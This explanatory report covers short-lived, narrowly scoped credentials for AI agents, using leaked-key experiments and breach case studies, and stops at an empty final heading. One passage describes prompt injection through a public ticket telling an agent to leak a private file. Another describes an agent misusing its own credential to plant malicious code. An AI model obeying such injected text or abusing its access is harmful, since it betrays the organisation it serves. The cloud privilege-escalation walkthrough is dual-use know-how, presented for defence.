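# Short-lived, narrowly scoped and just-in-time credentials for AI agents

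## What credentials agents hold, and what can be limited about them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending mail. Most of these actions involve a service that checks whether the caller has permission. The agent presents a credential, which is any data the service accepts as proof of that permission.

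An agent's credential is often a fixed string that someone created once, pasted into a configuration file and forgot. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys of this type, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity. The alternative is a credential that is created when a task starts, permits only what that task needs, and expires within minutes or hours. This approach predates AI agents; Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, advised web services to issue tokens that last an hour or less and work only at the service they are meant for.

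### One agent, three services

A coding agent might have to fix a bug. It reads the ticket in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, and changes the code in one GitHub repository. It then writes the finished program to one storage bucket, a named container for files, at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

A developer can set this up quickly by giving the agent credentials for the developer's own accounts. For Jira, the developer creates an API token and pastes it into the agent's configuration. A new token lasts one year unless the user picks a shorter lifetime. Atlassian added an expiry date to older tokens only in 2025, and the last of those expired in May 2026. For GitHub, the developer creates a "classic" personal access token. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, this token can access every repository in every organisation the developer has access to, plus all the developer's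 personal repositories. GitHub recommends an expiry date but doesn't require one. It deletes tokens that go unused for a year, but an agent that works every week will keep its token in use. For the bucket, the developer supplies an AWS access key, which doesn't expire.

So an agent that needs only one ticket, one repository and one bucket has access to most of what the developer can reach. Someone who copies its configuration file today could still read the company's other repositories months from now.

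The company could instead give the same agent credentials made for the job. On GitHub, it registers an app, which has an identity separate from any employee's. When the task starts, the app requests an installation access token, specifying the one repository and the permissions it needs. GitHub returns a token that expires after an hour. This narrowing is optional, though. If the request doesn't name a repository, the token covers every repository the installation can access.

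AWS similarly lets an agent's software request a role, a set of permissions that a program can borrow, for as little as 15 minutes. The request can include a session policy, which lists allowed operations. According to AWS, the resulting credential permits only what both the role and the policy allow, so the policy can remove permissions but never add them. For example, a policy that allows operations on only one storage bucket confines the agent to that bucket.

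Jira access is harder to limit. Atlassian's *Manage API tokens for service accounts* describes tokens limited to permissions such as "read:jira-work", which would stop the agent from editing tickets. But the agent could still read every ticket its account can see, and an ordinary Atlassian API token cannot be set to expire less than a day after its creation. How tightly a credential can be limited depends on what the service allows, and services differ a lot.

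### The kinds of credential

An API key is a fixed secret string that identifies a caller to a service and usually works until someone deletes it. All three credentials in the first version of the example are API keys in this sense, though Atlassian and GitHub call theirs tokens.

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, without further proof of identity. Bearer tokens can still be short-lived; GitHub's installation token, for example, expires after one hour. API keys have the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service receiving a static key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised copy of it.

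The next two terms come from OAuth, the standard by which many web services let one program act for a user. Before OAuth, a user who wanted a budgeting program to read a bank account gave the program the bank password. With OAuth, the user approves the request at the bank, and the program receives an access token, a string that represents a limited permission and that the program sends with each request. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, explains that keeping these tokens short-lived limits the harm if one leaks.

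A program that works all day would then need a new approval every hour, so the issuer may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens with the same permissions or fewer. Jones and Hardt's sample reply from an issuer contains both a refresh token and an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, never to the service that holds the data, so it is exposed far less often than the access token. But a thief who gets the refresh token can keep obtaining access tokens for as long as it stays valid, unless the issuer also requires some other proof from the program.

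Scope is the set of resources and operations that a credential permits. OAuth has a field for scope but defines no standard scope names, so each issuer invents its own, and the service receiving the token has to enforce them. These scopes tend to be broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "email.send", which permits sending mail but doesn't limit which mail, to whom, or as part of what task.

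Some tokens are meaningless strings that the service looks up in a database. Others carry their own terms in readable form, together with a digital signature from the issuer, so that nobody can alter the terms without breaking the signature. These are signed tokens, and the common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, lists the fields that a signed access token should contain. The four that matter most here would look roughly like this in a token for the coding agent:

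| Field | What it records | In the coding agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The issuer | The company's token server |
| aud | The audience, meaning the service that should accept the token | The code-hosting service |
| exp | The moment of expiry | 10:15 on the day of the task |
| scope | The permissions | Read and write code in one repository |

Other fields record when the token was issued, whom it represents, which program requested it, and its serial number. A service that receives the token checks the signature against the issuer's key, and checks that the token came from the expected issuer, names the service in its audience field, and has not expired. Bertocci allows some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes. Three minutes of leeway makes little difference to a token that lasts a day, but it means that a service accepts a five-minute token for eight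 minutes.

A signed token can still be long-lived. The sample token in Bertocci's text was issued in April 2021 and expires in December, about 245 days later. The sample is only an illustration, but the format would allow a real token to last that long. GitHub started putting a JWT inside its installation tokens in April 2026, and those tokens still last one hour.

### Four properties that people run together

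People use "short-lived credentials" loosely to mean several different improvements. *What is just-in-time access?*, an IBM explainer (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), distinguishes two of them, limiting how much access someone gets and limiting when they get it. It also helps to ask how long a credential lasts, what it can reach, when someone creates it, and who can use it. A credential can do well on any one of these four and badly on the rest.

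An administrator token that expires after five minutes is short-lived but not narrowly scoped. It isn't just-in-time either if a scheduled job writes a new one to a shared file every five minutes, whether or not any task needs it. The file then always contains a live token that anyone with read access can use. Five minutes is enough time for a script to delete a database or create a new administrator account that will outlast the token.

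GitHub's newer "fine-grained" personal access tokens can have the opposite fault of being narrowly scoped but long-lived. A developer can limit one to reading the contents of a single private repository, then choose no expiry date unless the organisation has set a maximum. That is about the narrowest access GitHub offers, though every such token can also read public repositories. But if a token with no expiry date was made two years ago and leaks today, whoever finds it can use it until somebody notices.

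Credentials can also be issued just in time, meaning that they are created only when a task needs them. This does not by itself limit how long they last or what they allow. For example, a start-up script could create an AWS access key with administrator rights each time an agent launches. Because AWS access keys do not expire, each run would leave behind another permanent administrator key unless the script also deleted it. Creating credentials on demand also raises a problem that Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox, in which the agent must prove its identity before it has anything to prove it with. They propose separating proof of identity from permission to act, and having a service, known as a credential broker, check the first before issuing the second.

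The last property is who can use the credential. A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the caller holds a particular private key, so a stranger who copies the token out of a log file can't use it. This doesn't limit the token's lifetime or scope. A company could issue one when it installs an agent and make it valid for ten years on every system the company owns. An intruder who took over the machine where the private key is stored could then use the token on all of those systems until it expired.

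By this measure, the coding agent's GitHub installation token does well because it lasts an hour, it reaches one repository, and the app requests it when the task starts. It is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires.

### What is different about an agent

The same four questions apply to any software that needs credentials, such as a nightly backup job. But an engineer can read the backup job's code and list the calls it will make. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish traditional software, whose developers largely fix its steps in advance, from agents, which work out their steps as they go, based on the task and whatever they have read so far.

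This makes scope hard to set. The ticket may describe a slow login page, but the fix may turn out to involve a second repository or the database, which nobody knows at the start. The operator has to choose between granting little access, which may leave the agent stuck, and granting a lot, which risks misuse. Badman and Kosinski write that organisations already tend to over-grant permissions to automated programs to keep them from breaking, and an agent's unpredictable route gives them another reason to do so.

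Agents also read text written by strangers and may follow instructions in it, which a backup job copying the same text cannot do. If the company takes bug reports from the public, anyone can file a ticket telling the agent, for example, to copy a private file into a public comment. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker only needs access to something the agent will read. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used it to get into private GitHub repositories.

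Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. If all of them share a key, they appear in the service's log as a single very busy caller, and cancelling the key to stop one misbehaving instance stops the rest. Giving each instance its own credential solves both problems but creates thousands of credential requests, far too many for a person to review one by one, so most have to be approved or denied under a written policy.

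Some agents run for days and need new tokens when their one-hour tokens expire. GitHub's own programming libraries fetch these automatically, and AWS lets a program request new credentials for as long as it has permission to do so. In both cases, the agent or some software near it needs a lasting way to get new credentials, which is much more useful to a thief than any single token.

### Three threats

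Whether short-lived, narrowly scoped, just-in-time credentials are worth the trouble depends on what one expects to go wrong. Three risks matter most, and these credentials help more against some than others.

The simplest case is a leaked credential, where a stranger finds a key in a public repository, a log file or a chat transcript. The credential's lifetime caps the usable window, the time during which the thief can use it. Scope caps the damage within that window, and a sender-constrained token may be useless to the thief. Badman and Kosinski quote figures from IBM, which sells software for managing credentials, that put the average time to contain a breach involving stolen credentials at about 246 days. A key that lasts for years would still work at the end of that period, while an hour-long token would have expired within the first hour, though expiry doesn't undo anything the thief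 did before then.

Many firms store credentials for their customers, so a breach at one firm can expose many customers. A service that runs coding agents, for instance, may hold credentials for the repositories of thousands of customers. Hardt and colleagues describe how, before OAuth, a break-in at any one application exposed the user's password and everything it protected. OAuth improved on this by replacing the password with tokens that give less access. But the firm still has a database full of secrets, and if they include refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens, the short life of the access tokens protects customers very little.

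Finally, an agent can misuse its own credential, because of injected text or bad judgement. The service has no reason to refuse the request, since the token is fresh and the right party holds it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is but cannot guarantee what it will do. A short lifetime is weak protection here, since an agent can do a lot in a few minutes and can often renew the token. A narrow scope protects more. The coding agent with the narrow GitHub token cannot touch the company's other private repositories, however badly it goes wrong. It can still put malicious code into the one repository it was assigned to change, because its job requires write access there.

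## How fast leaked credentials are used, and how long they stay valid

How much a short expiry time helps depends on how quickly attackers find leaked credentials and how long those credentials would otherwise have kept working, both of which researchers have measured. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it three weeks later, but someone who tries it within seconds of the leak has most of the hour to use it.

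### Keys leaked on purpose

Researchers measure how quickly leaked keys are used by creating an AWS access key with few permissions, posting it somewhere developers leak keys by accident, and reading AWS's logs to see who uses it and for what. The first three experiments described here come from Codatus, Entro and Clutch, which all sell products that address this kind of problem and stand to gain from alarming numbers.

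In 2026, Codatus, which is building a monitor for repository settings, put a live AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and then made them public for a fixed time. It tested five durations, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories at each. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) reports that the earliest use of a key came six minutes after its repository went public, and that most first visits came around the eighth minute. No outsider used a key from any of the 60-second repositories. Keys that had already been copied still worked after their repositories were made private again, and 38 of the 139 recorded uses came after that point.

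peternovakdev, who ran the experiment in *We made 75 private repos public on a timer*, had expected even 60 seconds to be enough. The likely reason it wasn't is that scanners look for new material in GitHub's feed of public events. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) explains that GitHub delays this feed slightly to give its own secret detection a chance to find leaks before attackers do. If so, the six minutes partly reflect this delay, and thieves might be faster without it.

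Three outside parties used keys from 32, 8 and 2 repositories, so at least 33 of the 75 keys went unused. That is more than twice the number that were public for only a minute.

GitHub also reports exposed AWS keys to AWS, which attaches a "quarantine" policy that removes some of the key's permissions. In the Codatus test this took between 4.5 and 9 hours, long after the first visitors arrived. In an April 2024 test described on ramimac.me, a key posted on GitLab, a smaller competitor of GitHub, went unnoticed for a week by thieves, GitLab and AWS. When a key was posted again with GitLab's secret detection turned on, which is off by default, AWS quarantined it in 22 seconds.

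In 2025, Entro, which sells software for managing machine credentials, leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that the first attempt to use a leaked key came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. The paper doesn't give the number of keys leaked or separate averages for the three sites, so keys could have been tried sooner on GitHub than on Reddit, for example.

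An older experiment suggests that how quickly attackers use a leaked key depends heavily on the site. In 2024 Clutch, another vendor in the same field, spread AWS keys over more than a dozen sites. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports that attackers used keys from GitHub within minutes, while keys on GitLab, Stack Overflow, Reddit and several other sites lasted one to five days before anyone tried them. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* lists the fastest times from a similar test by Cybenari, a security firm. The two firms tested several of the same sites, and their results differed widely for some. Of the sites in the table, Docker Hub distributes packaged programs, while PyPI and npm distribute code libraries for Python and JavaScript.

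| Where the key leaked | First use in Clutch's test | Fastest use in Cybenari's test |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 127 seconds |
| Docker Hub | Within minutes | 6.9 days |
| PyPI | Within hours | 119 seconds |
| Pastebin | Within hours | 50 minutes |
| npm | Never | Under 60 seconds |

The tests used too few keys per site to show which firm is right about npm, and the bots watching these sites probably change over time. Results were consistent across all the tests only for GitHub, where first use came between two and 15 minutes after the leak. Eight minutes is a reasonable working estimate for a key leaked on GitHub, but not for one pasted into a forum.

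### Checking a key and abusing it

Most "uses" in these experiments did no damage. Bots test whether an AWS key is live by calling GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account and user that the key belongs to. Of the 139 uses that Codatus recorded, 126 came from a single operation that made only this call. Another 8 were the same check, made by a machine running TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches for leaked secrets. The other 5, all from one machine, went further and listed the account's servers and database tables.

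A headline figure such as "exploited in minutes" may count security firms along with criminals. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that tracks attacks, published a test in which keys posted to GitHub set off alerts within minutes, and almost all of the alerts came from one company. Two scanning services also emailed Codatus to warn it about the leak.

But checking whether a key works can be the first step in a theft. The busiest visitor in the Codatus test kept testing its captured keys for a day, which is unusual for someone who only wants to warn the owner but would make sense for someone selling stolen keys, who needs to know which ones still work.

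The intruders who accessed Entro's account were more plainly hostile. One looked up how much the account was spending, presumably to see what it was worth. Another checked nine times which AI models the account could run. Hundreds of attempts to run those models at Entro's expense followed, but failed because Entro had blocked them in advance. Cabra cites an estimate that such theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In Clutch's test, attackers logged in to the test accounts, gave themselves more permissions and tried to use the firm's computing power. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a group that exploited real victims in a similar way, watching GitHub for exposed AWS keys and using them to mine cryptocurrency. Paz, writing for AWS, reports that in the incidents its response team sees, attackers most often get in through exposed long-term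 credentials.

The fastest attempt at abuse happened outside GitHub. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers offering fake ".env" files, the kind of file where developers often keep a program's keys. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo collected seventeen sets of AWS credentials from one of them and, ten seconds later, was trying to use them to run Amazon's cheapest language model. AWS refused all nineteen calls because the decoy credentials had no permissions. A machine in Brussels showed the same ten-second delay on 3 September.

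The thief's software also looked for the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Aider, programs for running AI models and coding agents. The decoys were temporary credentials, but that made no difference because the thief needed only ten seconds to use them.

### From stolen key to administrator in eight minutes

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) traces the steps of a real intrusion on 28 November 2025, observed by Sysdig, a vendor of cloud security software. The intrusion shows what an attacker can quickly do with a working key, which the decoys couldn't show because they granted no permissions.

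The intruder found a valid AWS key in a public storage bucket that held data for the victim's AI models. The key belonged to an ordinary user account that could not create administrators, but could read widely across the company's AWS account and change programs in Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand.

After looking around, the intruder tried and failed to borrow roles with names like "sysadmin". But one of the Lambda programs ran with administrator rights, and the intruder replaced its code with code that created an access key for another user and printed that key in the program's reply. The first user chosen, "adminGH", was not an administrator despite the name. The intruder revised the code and eventually got a key for a user who was. The successful run came eight minutes after the intruder stole the first key. Brucato and Clark suspect that a language model wrote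 the code, partly because it was so thorough for code written so quickly.

The lifetime of the stolen key no longer mattered from then on. The intruder created new keys for several existing users, added an administrator account named "backdoor-admin", and eventually operated under 19 identities. The intruder also rented an expensive server inside the account and set up a web page there that would have given access even after the company cancelled every AWS credential.

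A short lifetime could still have stopped this attack at the start. Nobody knows how long the key had been in the bucket, but a one-hour credential saved there would have worked only if the intruder opened the file before it expired. Brucato and Clark recommend temporary credentials for this reason. They also recommend limiting who may change Lambda code, which would have blocked this route even with a key that never expires.

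### How long leaked keys keep working

In most cases the owner has far more than eight minutes to cancel a leaked key, and doesn't.

Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, published the largest recent count, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, alongside the launch of a new product. The count covers 64,024 AWS keys that the company's scanners found in public code, AI training datasets, packaged software and build logs between August 2022 and August 2026. On 10 August 2026 the company retested the 10,616 keys for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still worked.

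The 88% survival rate covers only keys that still worked when the scanners found and tested them, so it is higher than the share of all leaked keys that survive. Owners who cancelled a key within the hour probably did so before any scanner found it, and the sample therefore leaves them out.

Truffle Security also reports that the median working key was 1,831 days old, or about five years. It could determine the age of only the 2,903 keys that had permission to look up their own creation date. Age is also measured from the key's creation, and the leak may have come years later. Still, of those 2,903 keys, only 25 were less than a month old, and 86% belonged to users who had no newer key that might have been a replacement.

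Many of these keys give access to nothing of value. Among the accounts whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July was three cents, which suggests old, forgotten experiments. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's AWS account. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary AWS users, 929 were already in quarantine, which means AWS had noticed the leak but the owner still hadn't deleted the key. Quarantine is a weak substitute for deletion because, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*, the policy still permits a long list of damaging actions.

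*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on ordinary websites. The researchers searched a stored copy of about 10 million popular websites from September 2025, including the scripts that load when a browser opens the page. A pattern-matching tool flagged roughly 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services. The researchers checked these with the services and found that 1,748 were live. Some belonged to banks and energy companies. One GitHub token gave access to 3,496 repositories.

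They then looked for the same credentials in older copies of the pages, going back up to five years. On average, a credential had been public for 12 months. A snapshot taken on one date is more likely to catch a leak that lasts two years than one that lasts two days, which pushes the average up. But every leak in the sample was still ongoing when the snapshot was taken, so the researchers could not measure its full duration, which pushes the average down.

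Demir and colleagues also tested the effect of telling owners about the leaks. They sent 9,746 emails and reached about 1,700 websites. Within 14 days, the number of credentials visible on those sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had saved a copy could still use it. The number still working on day 172 was 660, more than half the number on the first day.

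For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, retested valid leaked secrets it had found since 2022. Of those found in 2025, 77% still worked, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. If the four groups are comparable, most owners who cancel a leaked secret do so within the first year, and very few do so later. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that replacing a key will break a running system that depends on it.

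ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) quotes a more hopeful figure from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, a median of 94 days to remediate a secret leaked on GitHub. That figure rests on only 141 events, as GitGuardian notes, and it may leave out leaks that nobody ever fixed. Even 94 days is a long time compared with eight minutes. Long exposures also happen at security agencies. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026) describes a contractor who left credentials of the US government's cybersecurity agency in a public repository for almost six months.

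*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) was the first large-scale study of secrets on GitHub. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), it also found that many secrets stayed valid long after they leaked. A credential with an expiry date stops working even if its owner never notices the leak, ignores the warning or is afraid to revoke or replace the credential.

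### Calculating the usable window

Combining the two measurements gives an estimate of how much a given lifetime helps. L is the credential's lifetime, and D is the delay between the leak and the thief's first attempt to use it. The estimate assumes that the leak happens at a random moment in the credential's life and that nobody cancels the credential early.

At the moment of the leak, the time remaining on the credential is then equally likely to be anything between zero and L. The credential still works at the thief's first attempt if the remaining time is longer than D. When D is shorter than L, the chance of that is:

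(L − D) / L = 1 − D/L

If the credential does still work, the time left to the thief is somewhere between zero and L − D, so it averages (L − D)/2. Multiplying this by the chance that the credential works gives the mean usable window over all leaks, including those where the thief gets nothing:

(L − D)² / 2L

When D is at least L, the credential has always expired and the window is zero. The table uses eight minutes for D, as in the Codatus test, and then ten seconds, as in hrbrmstr's test.

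| Lifetime | Chance it still works after 8 minutes | Mean usable window if D is 8 minutes | Mean usable window if D is 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Over 99.9% | About 45 days | About 45 days |
| 1 hour | 87% | 22.5 minutes | 29.8 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 47% | 1.6 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0 | 2.3 minutes |

Replacing 90-day keys brings by far the biggest absolute gain. Moving to one-hour credentials cuts the mean window from about 45 days to under half an hour. Even 90-day replacement is better than common practice. A survey by SANS, a security training company, found that only 8% of organisations replace more than three-quarters of their machine credentials that often.

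Cutting the token lifetime from one hour to 15 minutes shortens the mean window by a factor of about fourteen if the thief takes eight minutes to try a stolen token, because more than half of the tokens expire before then. If the thief takes ten seconds, the window shrinks only by a factor of four, the same as the lifetime. Very short lifetimes help most when they are close to the time thieves need to try a stolen token.

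For the coding agent that works with Jira, GitHub and AWS, how long a leaked credential stays valid depends largely on the limits each service sets. The lifetime of its GitHub installation token matches the second row, and its AWS role sessions can be shortened to match the third. Even at the one-day minimum, its Atlassian token would still work more than 99% of the time eight minutes after a leak, with a mean window of just under 12 hours. None of the three credentials can be made short-lived enough for the five-minute row.

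Where a five-minute token is possible, the zero in that row holds only with little or no clock leeway. With three minutes of leeway, one in four leaked tokens would still have worked, though not for long, when the earliest visitor in the Codatus test arrived after six minutes.

Delays also vary from thief to thief, so an average alone can mislead. Entro's average was 17 minutes, by which time every 15-minute token would have expired, but its fastest visitor took nine minutes and would have found 40% of them still working. Nobody ever tried many of the keys in the Codatus test, so their usable window is zero whatever their lifetime.

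The assumption that a token leaks at a random moment can also fail. If an agent prints its token to a public log at the start of every task, each token leaks when it is new, and the thief can use it for the full L − D, or 52 minutes of an hour. This probably explains a result that Clutch Security (2024) announced as proof that replacing keys on a schedule doesn't work. Clutch replaced leaked keys every hour, leaked the new ones as well, and found that attackers compromised them at the same rate. That result is expected when every new key leaks and thieves need only minutes to use it. The test provides little evidence about cases where a key leaks once, its replacement stays secret, and the old key stops working.

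### Where expiry stops helping

Malware on the agent's own machine breaks the model more seriously. It copies credentials while they are in use, so D can be close to zero, and it can copy each new token as it arrives. Expiry then helps only after someone has removed the malware.

Stolen credentials often change hands, though, and that takes time. Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a batch of data that malware had taken from 5,871 computers and that a criminal channel gave away on 2 August 2026. Going by their listed expiry dates, 9,213 of 9,829 Google login tokens were unexpired that day, compared with 164 of 561 from Anthropic. Okta didn't try the tokens, so some may have stopped working for other reasons. It also found many signed tokens with lifetimes of a few minutes to an hour, too short to be useful by the time stolen data circulates this way. Criminals give such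 batches away to attract paying customers, who presumably get fresher data.

But the same malware can also steal refresh tokens, which renew access tokens, and then the access token's lifetime is the wrong value for L in the formula. The intruder in the Sysdig case got lasting access without a refresh token, by using the first key to create others. A break-in that takes eight minutes, as that one did, requires a credential with at least eight minutes left. If a credential leaks at a random point in its lifetime and the thief uses it at once, an hour-long credential lasts long enough 87% of the time and a 15-minute one 47% of the time. If the thief first needs eight minutes to find it, the chances drop to 73% and zero.

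These estimates are all calculated from decoys and samples of leaked keys. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing the number of breaches at organisations before and after they switched to short lifetimes. Advocates instead argue from the design of short-lived credentials. For example, the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Dynamic Ephemeral Credentials* calls them the "gold standard" because software issues them automatically and they expire within minutes or hours. A good study would be hard to do because a company that shortens lifetimes may also tighten permissions and start scanning for leaks at about the same time, making it difficult to tell which change helped.

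## Breaches that long-lived tokens made possible or worse

Without such a study, the evidence has to come from individual breaches. Enough is public about three recent cases to tell which credential the thieves took, what it gave access to and roughly how long it worked. Two of the three began at companies selling AI products that stored tokens for their users.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies connect it to their customer records in Salesforce. Each company approved the connection once, and Drift then held OAuth tokens for that company's Salesforce account.

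The break-in started months before anyone misused those tokens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* (2025), Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took its customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account. The date of the token theft and the age of the tokens do not seem to be public.

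*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves then queried the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. They counted the records of each type, including sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* (2025) puts the number of affected organisations at more than 700.

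Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted more credentials, because the exported data was searched for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Customers sometimes paste credentials into support cases when asking for help. Cloudflare (2025), a network company that keeps its support cases in Salesforce, was one of the victims. The thieves looked around its account on 9 August and copied data between 12 and 17 August, according to The Record. Cloudflare later searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them, having seen no suspicious activity involving them.

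Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Revoking them by 11 August would have protected Cloudflare's data, but someone would have had to notice the theft by then, and the thieves were using valid tokens from an approved application. Their network addresses looked odd, though, because 18 of the 20 that Larsen and colleagues list belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, it would have refused the calls from Tor.

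The thieves also used tokens for Drift's email product to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read the rest of each company's mail. The Salesforce tokens gave access to much more. A sales agent plausibly needs to read sales opportunities, but it is less clear why it would need thousands of support cases.

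### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents can write documents and act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, was not a customer, but one of its employees signed up with a work Google account. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee granted the product "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this.

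Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment in March 2026. It hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached systems holding customers' environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading its value afterwards. The intruder decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

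Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October. It says the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a small number it found later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone using the name of the extortion group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, though an analyst at Google thought the seller was probably an impostor. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects wouldn't make them safe, because the stolen secrets might still work at other services.

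Published accounts give different timelines for the Vercel breach. In the first version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the compromise began in June 2024 and lasted 22 months. On 21 April, the security company corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform. The February date comes from Hudson Rock, which tracks stolen credentials and found that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer that month. Trend Micro treats that infection as the confirmed start of the attack, but Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) calls the connection between the infection and the attack unconfirmed.

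Trend Micro also puts the first use of the Google token in March, but neither company's statement gives a date. The employee's grant was at most about nine months old when the intruder copied the token, because the product had existed for only that long.

Whatever the exact dates, shutting down Context.ai's servers did not cancel the tokens, because Google had issued them. A copy held elsewhere would keep working until it expired or someone revoked it. In March, Context.ai could have asked Google to revoke every user's token, but that would have protected Vercel only if the intruder had not yet used the employee's token to gain further access.

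A Vercel customer said OpenAI had sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked API key that existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report. If it is correct, the key leaked at least nine days before Vercel told customers to replace their secrets.

### Trivy

Trivy is a free security scanner from Aqua Security that many companies run automatically whenever they build software. In late February 2026, attackers stole secrets from one of the project's build jobs, including a personal access token for "aqua-bot", an account that published Trivy's releases. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, found that at least 33 automated workflows used this token, and inferred from the attackers' later actions that the token gave write access to several repositories.

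Aqua Security disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Proulx first wrote that the company had never replaced aqua-bot's token, then corrected this. A scheduled job that depended on the token failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, as it would if someone had replaced the token and only later updated the job.

On 19 March the attackers attacked again, using aqua-bot to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub builds. Builds that used one of those labels ran a program that copied keys and tokens from the build machine before carrying out the usual scan. More than 10,000 workflows refer to the component, and the malicious labels stayed up for about 12 hours.

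In a GitHub security advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), Trivy's maintainers suggest that the attackers may have got back in because Aqua Security replaced its credentials over a few days instead of all at once. The attackers could have used a credential that still worked to read the new ones. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the replacement as incomplete, which left the attackers with some working credentials. Both explanations may be true. Proulx, writing the day after the attack, called the attackers' route back in an open question.

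### How gradual rotation hands over new secrets

Rotation means replacing a credential and disabling the old one. It can fail when a thief holds several credentials and one of them gives access to where the team stores the replacements.

Suppose a project stores three credentials for its build system. Token A can change build jobs, which can read the stored credentials. Token B can publish releases, and token C can upload packages. A thief has copied all three.

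1. On Monday the team replaces B and C, disables the old ones and stores the new ones.
2. That night the thief uses A, which still works, to run a build job that copies the new B and C.
3. On Tuesday the team replaces A and disables the old one.

The team has now replaced everything, but the thief can still publish releases and upload packages. If B can also change build jobs, the thief can use it to get the new A.

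Disabling A first would have prevented this. But the team would need to know which tokens can reach the stored credentials, directly or through a build job, and that is hard to work out when tokens have broad permissions. The safer method is to disable every credential the thief might hold, check that no other access remains, and only then create the new ones. Everything that depends on the old credentials stops working in the meantime. Replacing just one token seems to have broken Trivy's scheduled job for up to a day and a half.

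Short-lived tokens make it easier to shut out a thief. If every token the thief has will expire within an hour, the team can stop issuing new ones, wait an hour and start again. This works only if the thief has nothing that can obtain new tokens, such as a refresh token or a password.

### Further damage from the Trivy attack

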